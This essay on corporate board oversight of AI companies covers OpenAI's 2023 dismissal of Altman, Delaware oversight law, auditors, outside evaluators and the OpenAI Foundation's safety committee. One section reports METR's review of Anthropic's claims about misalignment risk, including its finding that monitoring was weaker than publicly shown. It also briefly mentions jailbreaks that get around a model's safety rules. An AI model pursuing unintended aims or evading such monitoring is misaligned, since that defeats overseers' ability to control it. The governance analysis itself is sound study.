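Helen Toner testified that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quotes her as adding, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things." The launch does not fit the theory of friendly boards well, because by Ilya Sutskever's account most directors were still on good terms with Altman then, so he had little to fear from telling them.

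A more mundane explanation is that nobody thought the launch mattered. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair defense against the charge of concealment, but it also suggests that OpenAI had no settled rule about which releases to tell the board about, and left management to guess.

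The OpenAI Startup Fund is harder to explain as an oversight. OpenAI set up the fund in 2021 to invest in young companies, using money from Microsoft and other investors, and Altman was its legal owner. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had not told the board this, although he presented himself as a director without a financial interest in OpenAI. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that the directors began asking about the fund after one of them overheard a conversation at a dinner party. OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. It transferred control to someone else in 2024. Even if Altman had no financial interest, directors need to know that the chief executive owns such a fund so they can judge for themselves whether he has a conflict of interest.

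Two other disputes concern the deployment safety board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft staff that was supposed to review powerful models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its search engine in India without that review. Microsoft denied this when The New York Times asked in 2024, then confirmed it and said the safety board had approved the test afterward. Hagey reported that an employee told one of OpenAI's directors about the test in a hallway, as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it. The missing review was Microsoft's lapse at least as much as OpenAI's. If Hagey's account is right and Altman and Brockman knew about the test, not telling the board was a separate failure.

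The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, is weaker. Sutskever's memo to the directors accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought the model needed to go before the safety board. In his deposition, Sutskever said that Murati had told him this and that he had never asked Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though at the time he had thought he did. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation" and could not recall the directors discussing whether to investigate further.

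Tasha McCauley described a loss of trust that did not depend on any one of these episodes. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the board had "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior staff had raised. She spoke of repeated crises caused by Altman's behavior and of a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. If she is right about the copying, the executives the directors might have used to check Altman's statements were becoming less reliable too.

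Altman denied in court that he had meant to deceive the board. Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that after six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". That contact gives their account some weight, but it cannot establish what he told their predecessors in 2022 and 2023. Their account covers the months after his dismissal, when a law firm had just examined his conduct and he had good reason to be careful. Both directors had also publicly backed him.

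Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, their paid expert, how a nonprofit board should view the GPT-4 Turbo allegation if it were true. He said that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. When Microsoft's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer replied that he did not need that knowledge to judge a board's responsibilities.

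Schizer is surely right on that point. A model that skipped a review might turn out to be safe only by luck, and if directors hear about the skipped review only when the model does harm, it is too late for them to prevent it. But his opinion relied on an allegation that Sutskever had put in writing and could not confirm.

The directors learned useful information from social media, at a dinner party, in a hallway and from a set of screenshots. These were poor substitutes for a reporting system because each depended on chance or on one person's willingness to talk, and the directors could not know what else they had missed.

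### The legal duty to have a reporting system

Delaware's courts expect directors to try to make sure that information reaches them. In *Caremark* (1996), stockholders sued the directors of a health-care company whose employees had broken the law on payments for patient referrals, which cost the company about $250 million. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system that they consider adequate. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they completely fail to set up such a system, or set one up and then deliberately ignore the information it produces.

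Plaintiffs rarely won these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had food-safety staff, and government inspectors visited its plants. But its board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring management to report problems. Managers had given the board some favorable information and withheld reports that were much worse. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

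The *Boeing* decision (2021) followed the same reasoning. Two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. According to the stockholders' complaint, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the directors. The Court of Chancery allowed the claim to proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes telling the board about serious warning signs, so an executive who hides them is at some legal risk too.

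Caremark is consistent with the protection directors get when they rely in good faith on officers' reports. A director misled by an executive is usually safe from liability, but one who never arranged to hear about the company's main danger may not be. The rule gives boards a practical reason to put safety on the agenda and keep minutes of the discussion, since stockholders who suspect a failure normally begin by asking to inspect the minutes.

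The duty is limited because directors are liable only for bad faith, so having a committee that meets regularly will normally protect them even if it misses the problem. The duty also mainly concerns obeying the law. Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety rules, but an AI company can do something dangerous that no statute forbids, and courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks that turn out badly. That gap is narrowing a little. States have begun to require AI developers to publish plans and report critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence* (2026). Directors with no means of knowing whether the company obeys these laws would be easier to hold liable.

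### Internal auditors and whistleblowers

When all of the directors' information comes through the chief executive, they depend on that person to keep them accurately informed. Large companies therefore employ internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work and report to a committee of the board. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that such a team would give an AI company's directors a more accurate picture of its risks. He also thought it could receive whistleblowers' complaints.

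WorldCom, an American telephone company, shows both the strength and the weakness of internal audit. In 2002 its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, was responsible for the entries. He was also Cooper's boss, and he asked her to delay the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and WorldCom dismissed Sullivan. The board found out because Cooper was willing to bypass the man who controlled her career, and a more cautious auditor might have waited as he asked.

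Few people can judge whether an AI company's safety test was any good, and many of them work on the teams that run the tests. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six companies promised to have an internal team that makes sure safety controls are working. Crowell & Moring note that the team is also supposed to fix any problems it finds. Internal auditors usually avoid combining these jobs because they would later have to inspect their own repairs.

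Whistleblower lines depend on employees noticing a problem and choosing to report it. OpenAI set up an anonymous line in 2024. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous channel for employees whose work is to manage catastrophic risks. The company must share their reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, but not with an officer whom the employee accuses. OpenAI's independent directors lacked a channel like this in 2023, when Sutskever had to send them his memo by disappearing email.

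A whistleblower line is useless if employees are afraid to use it. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. People who had heard of those terms would have had reason to doubt its promises of anonymity. Whistleblower lines are also better suited to incidents than to general decline. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 with a public statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that people needed to talk about culture, beyond specific rules or new laws. That complaint would be hard to fit into a form with fields for the date and place of a violation, and it is unclear what a director would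 do with it on its own.

### Outside evaluators with staff-level access

Outside evaluators do not depend on a company's chief executive for promotion. The best known in advanced AI is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access to information similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

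METR's earlier work shows why the access matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or veto its publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

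Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They concluded from examples Anthropic had left out of the public version that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

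"METR agrees that the risk is low" would be an accurate one-line summary for a board paper, but it could easily mislead directors because it leaves out why the risk is low. If the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve, and the board should be asking what will keep it low then. The person who writes the summary has considerable influence over whether directors ask that question.

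METR had more information when it reviewed another section of the same report, about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave it internal data over about eleven weeks and let it interview staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them is not a reliable test of what access adds. Still, it is hard to see how METR could have found this understatement from the public report alone.

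Despite METR's greater access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. These are plausible reasons to redact the public version, but not the copy that goes to the directors, who are entitled to the company's secrets.

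Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, is not independent enough, and has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

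METR does meet some of the usual tests of independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which suggests that it is not merely protecting its access. In May 2026, it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026).

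The complaint that the team is too small is harder to answer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, interviewed for the same article, thought the arrangement was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both could be right, since six people can find real problems and still not know what they missed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the evaluators raise E only for the subjects they have time to study.

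To be useful to a board, evaluators need to be able to reach the directors without asking management first. They do not need the power to stop a release, because the board already has it. They would also be more secure if only the directors, and not the chief executive, could end their access.

### The external auditors due by the end of 2026

On December 3, 2026, the White House met the six companies that had signed its accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor the safety of its models. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is keeping to the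 accord.

The committee is the most promising part of this for directors. Crowell & Moring explain that it will oversee the internal team and the auditor and receive reports from both. American financial auditing changed in a similar way after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Since 2002, a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, has had to appoint the outside auditor, set its pay and supervise its work. Before that, managers often chose the firm that checked their figures, and in many cases also bought profitable consulting services from it. How much the new committees help directors will depend largely on whether AI companies let them choose the auditors or leave the choice to management.

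The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start work without an agreed list of what to check. The companies that signed the accord plan to meet regularly to set the standards themselves, whereas a financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with rules that somebody else wrote. The companies signed voluntarily, and the accord suggests only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

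Even a weak audit could change the legal position of the directors who receive it. A board that has heard nothing about a danger can argue that its reporting system failed despite an honest effort. Directors who receive an auditor's written warning and do nothing are much closer to the deliberate neglect that *Stone v. Ritter* described. This risk should make committees take the reports seriously, but it also gives managers and cautious directors a reason to prefer auditors who describe their worst findings vaguely or mention them only in conversation.

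## Advice, dissent and resignation as means of influence

A director who learns of a danger still has to get the company to act on it. The four directors who dismissed Sam Altman had a majority, but a director with a concern usually starts out alone, without the votes to stop anything. The director then has to rely on persuasion, which can range from a quiet question to a public resignation. Directors who take the stronger steps tend to lose the access and trust that the milder ones depend on.

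### One director's options

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in ten days, and one member of its seven-person board thinks the safety tests were too hurried. The director does not know what the other six think. The table lists steps the director could take, roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Step | What it can change | What it costs in access and trust | Can the director take it back? |
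|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the chief executive privately | Managers may repeat a test or move the date themselves | Very little, unless the director does it constantly | Yes |
| Request a paper on the tests | The release may slip while staff write it, and every director sees the same facts | Staff time and some irritation | Yes, until the paper circulates |
| Put an objection in the minutes | Probably not this release, but nobody can later deny the warning | Colleagues may think the director is protecting themselves at the others' expense | No, though the director can record a change of mind |
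| Move to delay the release | A majority can stop it | Colleagues must take sides, and a defeat shows how little support the director has | Yes, before the vote; afterward only the board can reverse it |
| Resign | Staff, investors or regulators may take notice if they learn the reason | The seat, the vote and the board papers | Only if someone reappoints the director |
| Criticize the company publicly | Outsiders with power over the company may step in | Managers may stop confiding, and colleagues may want the director gone | A retraction is possible, but people have already read the criticism |
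| Vote to remove the chief executive | Someone else makes the next decision | A failed attempt ends the working relationship; a successful one may drive out staff | Only by rehiring, probably on the chief executive's terms |

Directors have a legal right to take some of the informal steps. A director of a Delaware corporation may inspect its records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's position, and a court can order the company to grant access if it refuses. The right covers only existing records, so a director who wants staff to run another test still depends on their goodwill or on the votes of other directors.

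An objection in the minutes mainly affects the other directors. They know that stockholders who suspect a failure will ask to see the minutes, so a specific written warning gives them a reason to reconsider the decision. The objection has limited legal effect, because Delaware's statute lets dissenting directors escape personal liability for a few kinds of decision, such as paying an unlawful dividend, but not for releasing an AI model.

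A director who moves to delay a release risks losing influence over it. Before the vote, the chief executive has to guess how many directors share the concern, and may postpone the release to avoid a fight. If the motion fails six to one, the chief executive learns that only one director supports a delay, and the release gains board backing it might not otherwise have had. Sounding out colleagues first can reduce this risk, but any of them might tell the chief executive, as Ilya Sutskever feared in 2023.

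### What the minutes of 402 meetings show

Boards meet in private, so researchers usually study public events, such as a change of chief executive, or interview directors, who may exaggerate their own usefulness. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) instead used minutes in their working paper *What do Boards Really Do?*, a version of which appeared in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2013. Eleven Israeli companies, nine wholly state-owned and two about half state-owned, each supplied a year of uncensored minutes from between 2007 and 2009. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and ran to 4,758 pages.

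Miriam Schwartz-Ziv sorted 2,459 items of business by hand. For each item she noted whether the directors made a decision or only heard an update, whether they asked for more information, and whether they voted as the chief executive wanted. She also noted any "initiative", meaning that the directors altered a proposal or worked out their own policy. She reviewed her coding at least twice, but no one else coded the items independently to check her judgment.

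Averaged across the companies, directors asked for further information or an update on 8% of items, ranging from 1% at one company to 21% at another. They took an initiative on 8.1% of items, and more than half of these initiatives were minor changes. They rejected the chief executive's proposal in 0.9% of votes, partly rejected it in another 1.5%, and disagreed among themselves in 3.3%. Management gave them more than one option in about 1% of decisions. Still, the directors did something other than listen and approve in 63% of the meetings.

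The voting figures, which make the directors look obedient, can hide both their objections and their influence. At two of the companies, directors wanted large cuts to the annual budget. One board told the chief executive to come back with a smaller budget. At the other, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved it unchanged. Schwartz-Ziv codes the first case as disagreement and the second as agreement, though both boards had objected to the same thing. Directors' influence can also be missed when a chief executive changes a plan before the vote because they have complained, since the minutes will show the board approving it.

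Some directors' questions achieved more than others. Two large companies asked their boards to approve expensive early-retirement plans. One board asked about the cost, received a total without the assumptions behind it, and approved the plan almost at once. The other received a detailed breakdown but also asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them. It approved the plan only at the next meeting, after getting the answers. A safety committee might delay a release in the same way, by asking for information.

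Directors at one company forced out a chief executive informally. The company's operating results had become so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. After many months, several directors made it clear that they wanted a change, and the chief executive found a job elsewhere. When it announced the departure, the company thanked the chief executive and did not mention any pressure. At least two of the four chief executives who left or were leaving during the study had gone under pressure that outsiders could not have detected.

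These percentages don't apply directly to AI companies. Government ministers appointed the Israeli directors, who earned only $185 to $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on results. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors to be more active. But Israeli law barred the chief executives from their own boards, whereas Altman and Dario Amodei sit on theirs, which may make open disagreement harder. The minutes also leave out phone calls and private conversations, which may account for much of the influence at any company.

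The general pattern probably carries over to AI companies, because it comes from part-time directors dealing with full-time managers. Earlier interviews with directors of large American companies found the same reluctance to confront a chief executive. Zico Kolter's sworn account of his safety committee at OpenAI also fits, though he was describing his own work. He said the committee formally requested a delay twice and that its questions caused many more delays. Directors in the Israeli study were least likely to resist on business matters, where they rejected or partly rejected only 1% of proposals, compared with 4.5% on personnel and benefits. If AI companies treat a model release as a business matter, a vote to stop one should be very rare.

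Some releases may never reach a board vote. When one Israeli company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive chose the new one and told the board afterward. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

### A complaint about ChatGPT

OpenAI's directors had a similar experience when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times reports. Zilis was not a neutral witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit, because she works for his company Neuralink and has four children with him. But she also called Altman a friend, and Helen Toner's testimony that the board had no advance notice supports hers.

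The complaint seems to have changed little. Local News Matters reports that, according to Toner's testimony, the board also did not know beforehand about GPT-4, which came out four months after ChatGPT. However, the reporter calls the product "ChatGPT-4" and may have confused GPT-4 with ChatGPT. If the report is right, the directors' extreme concern did not even get them notice of the next major launch. Toner did say that the procedures of the deployment safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft became "less slapdash" over time. The directors' complaints may have helped, but so might the growing attention to OpenAI's products.

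A complaint without a consequence can leave directors worse off than silence, because it makes the executive less likely to expect a penalty after the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive thinks there is a 40% chance that the board is strict and a 60% chance that it is lenient. A strict board follows 80% of its complaints with a penalty, and a lenient board 10%. The executive therefore expects the first complaint to lead to a penalty with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38%. If no penalty follows, the chance that the board is strict falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.54), or about 13%. The expected chance of a penalty is then 19% for the second complaint and, if that also brings no penalty, 12% for the third.

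However, an executive who assumes that complaints can be ignored could be badly wrong. OpenAI's directors had been complaining for about a year when four of them went straight to dismissal, the most severe step in the table. An executive who has learned to ignore complaints gets no useful warning of a dismissal, and the board misses the chance to get what it wants with less disruption. After ChatGPT's release, for example, a majority of OpenAI's directors could have passed a rule requiring management to tell them before releasing any major product, without dismissing anyone.

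Zilis also described a vaguer worry, about a large agreement OpenAI was considering to buy energy from Helion, a company trying to generate power by nuclear fusion. Altman and Greg Brockman had financial interests in Helion, which they disclosed, and both stayed out of the vote, as the usual rules require. Zilis still had a bad feeling about what she called a "major bet on a speculative technology". A director in that position has no breach of the rules to report, so questioning the merits of the deal may be the only useful response.

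### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023, while she was a director of OpenAI, Toner and two colleagues published a paper called *Decoding Intentions* through her employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies can make believable promises about AI. CSET's summary recommends "costly signals", which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it breaks the promise. For example, a company might publicly commit to testing its models or pay for testing facilities in advance.

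One of the paper's three case studies compared AI companies. Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for giving up an early lead by holding back its Claude model until another company had released something similar. They thought this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off. They gave OpenAI some credit for publishing a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but wrote that the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. They also mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", which let users get around a model's safety rules.

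Altman asked to speak to Toner. According to Local News Matters, she testified that he was "concerned about the content of the paper" while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman told colleagues in an email that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

Altman and Sutskever discussed removing Toner from OpenAI's board. The bylaws required the votes of four of the six directors, so even with Brockman's support they would have needed one more, from Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley or Toner herself. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should obviously go. According to Hagey, McCauley had said no such thing. In December 2023, The New Yorker reported, citing a person familiar with Altman's views,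 that he admitted he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but denied manipulating the board.

Sutskever testified that he found it strange for Toner to publish the paper and that doing so was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He gave little further reason. He could not recall what Toner had criticized, but he remembered that the paper praised Anthropic, so the praise for a competitor may have bothered him more than the criticism. A few weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman. Axios (2023) noted reports that the paper was one source of the tension between Altman and the board. According to Hagey, the attempt to remove Toner did more damage than the paper, because it gave the directors another reason to doubt what Altman told them.

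There is a good case that Toner was entitled to publish. OpenAI was a charity whose directors owed their loyalty to its mission to benefit all of humanity, and honest research on AI companies could serve that mission even when it embarrassed OpenAI. The company had put a policy researcher on its board, presumably for her expertise. If she could criticize every AI company except her own, readers would have good reason to distrust the rest of her work. The passages on OpenAI concerned public events, so she did not need to reveal confidential information.

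Toner can be criticized for publishing the paper even if it was right. Readers, including regulators, may assume that a director's criticism rests on inside knowledge, even when every fact in it is public. Managers who expect a director to write about them will be more guarded, which makes it harder for the whole board to supervise them. Toner also had other ways to influence OpenAI that the public lacked, including a vote on the board.

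On balance, the right to publish seems worth protecting at a charity of this kind, provided that the director uses public information and warns the board beforehand. A warning gives the company time to prepare and colleagues a chance to correct mistakes. Using the right can still be unwise. The paper had no obvious effect on how OpenAI released its models, and Toner nearly lost her seat over it.

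OpenAI later accepted considerable frankness from a director. When Christiano joined the Foundation's board in 2026, he published his warning about the industry but added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He stated his views at the outset and did not single out OpenAI for blame, so nobody could feel ambushed the way Altman may have in 2023.

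### Observers, who can speak but not vote

A board observer can use only the informal steps in the table. An observer's right to attend usually comes from a contract, and the company can normally ask the observer to leave while the directors discuss legal advice or a conflict of interest. Observers generally do not owe the company the duties of loyalty and care that directors do, so an investor's observer can listen with the investor's interests in mind.

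Microsoft got an observer seat on OpenAI's board after Altman's dismissal took it by surprise, and Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, filled the seat. An observer probably would not have prevented the surprise. The four directors who dismissed Altman kept their plan from two fellow directors, including the chair, and could have kept it from an observer too.

In July 2024 Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, telling OpenAI that the role was no longer necessary because the new board had made significant progress. Microsoft had another reason to leave, since competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were by then looking into the two companies' relationship. Later that month, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report, and sitting in on a competitor's board meetings invites questions about how a company uses the information.

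Microsoft probably lost little influence by giving up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI still depended on it for computing power, and Microsoft's most effective move in 2023, the offer to hire OpenAI's whole staff, had not required a place in the boardroom. OpenAI decided to hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead of having board observers.

An observer seat can be more useful to someone who has a vote elsewhere. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that Christiano, the observer at OpenAI Group, also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He can use what he hears as an observer when the committee votes on whether to stop a release.

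### Leaving, or staying to argue

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, published by the economist Albert Hirschman in 1970, is the best-known account of how people choose between leaving an organization they are unhappy with, which he called exit, and staying to try to change it, which he called voice. A complaint has more influence if the person making it might leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most about quality may go first, and the organization loses its best critics. Loyalty keeps people arguing for longer before they leave.

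Hirschman also described how an organization can make a dissenter harmless. He drew on a former official's account of the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War, in which doubters kept their jobs and objected in meetings. President Johnson is said to have greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The doubters could feel they had done their duty, and everyone else could predict and discount their objections. A safety-minded director who loses every vote six to one may end up in the same role, and the company can still cite that director as evidence that it listens.

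A single director's threat to leave is usually weak because a board can replace a part-time director in weeks. The threat from OpenAI's employees in November 2023 was strong because the company could not run without them. Resignation also changes the balance of votes among the directors who stay. On a board of seven, three dissenters need one more vote to win. If one of them resigns and the seat stays empty, the remaining two need two more votes. Departures can also help dissenters, as at OpenAI, where three directors' exits earlier in 2023 made it possible to dismiss Altman.

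Sutskever, Toner and McCauley obtained an outside investigation of Altman's conduct in return for leaving. They could bargain with their seats only because the other side badly wanted them to go. Toner and McCauley then spoke more freely than they could have as directors. In The Economist in May 2024, they argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves and called for regulation. In Hirschman's terms, they had used exit and then voice, but they were now addressing governments and the public.

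The prominent departures in 2025 and 2026 do not look like protests. Larry Summers resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025 after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025). Two founding members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left when their terms ended in January 2026, as CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports.

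Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the Trust that month and left in August. Anthropic announced that he had stepped down to join the company. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* says he reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Someone who leaves an oversight body to work for the company it oversees does not fit well into Hirschman's scheme. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's conduct as a trustee. But trustees who think the company might hire them have an incentive to avoid making enemies there, and a waiting period between the two roles would weaken that incentive.

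These departures are a poor test of Hirschman's account, because the official reasons for them can be incomplete. The Israeli minutes showed chief executives leaving under pressure while their companies thanked them in public, and directors can leave the same way. American securities rules make it harder for listed companies to hide a director's disagreement. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and its executives know that is the reason, the company must report the disagreement within four business days. It must also publish any letter the director sends about it. The rule does not cover the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors, or the directors of OpenAI, which is not listed.

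## OpenAI since 2025: a charity's board and a committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the business, can stop the release of a model that the company's managers want to launch. The committee is made up of a few directors, who can act without the others, whereas a director who wants to stop a release usually has to win over most of the board. OpenAI promised to preserve the committee's power in October 2025, when it needed two attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring.

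### How the Foundation kept control

OpenAI originally proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan in October 2024 and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They could intervene because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI revised the plan in 2025 after "engagement and prompting" from both offices. The nonprofit would control the business, which would become a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

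OpenAI set out its commitments in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and made similar ones to Delaware. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain, who had opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions. Their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal.

The Foundation began with 26% of OpenAI Group. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* values the whole company at $852 billion, which would make the stake a little under a quarter. The stake gives the Foundation money for grants, but its sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors comes from its Class N shares, regardless of the stake's size. The Foundation can also remove directors. Neither state's text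 describes this power as the Foundation's alone, so other shareholders may have it too, but they could not choose the replacement.

The Foundation also has vetoes. OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- sell the company or its material assets;
- change the mission in its charter;
- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that vote on directors, apart from some Class B shares;
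- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that would particularly harm the holder of the Class N shares.

These vetoes protect the Foundation's control of the company, but none covers budgets, data centers, the choice of chief executive or the start of a training run. If the Foundation dislikes what OpenAI Group does in those areas, it has to persuade the Group's directors or replace them.

The Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, so their duties depend on what counts as a safety issue. Suppose staff ask to delay a launch by three weeks for more tests, and the product would bring in $300 million in those weeks. The directors must ignore the $300 million if they treat the request as a safety issue, but must take it into account if they treat the request as a scheduling issue. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it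 separates safety issues from other issues.

The rule also bars directors from considering profit but still allows them to favor a fast release. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a model early would benefit humanity, perhaps by helping medical researchers, and vote for it on those grounds.

### How the committee would stop a release

The committee had much less power when OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it, so he was helping to review his own company's safety decisions. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. A written board resolution that month set out the authority the committee still has.

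OpenAI's staff begin a release by testing the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its public release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, "may" review the conclusions, and the committee may oversee them. That wording leaves managers some room to decide what the committee sees. The practice seems firmer for major releases. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests, and Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial refers to a "final review".

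As chair, Kolter is entitled to attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and to receive everything its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they get about safety and security. This prevents managers from telling those directors something and keeping it from him. It does not help if managers withhold information from both, and the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained mainly about not being informed.

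The committee then decides, normally by a majority of the members present. It can clear the model, ask for more evidence, require changes such as stronger safeguards, or halt the release. It can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards.

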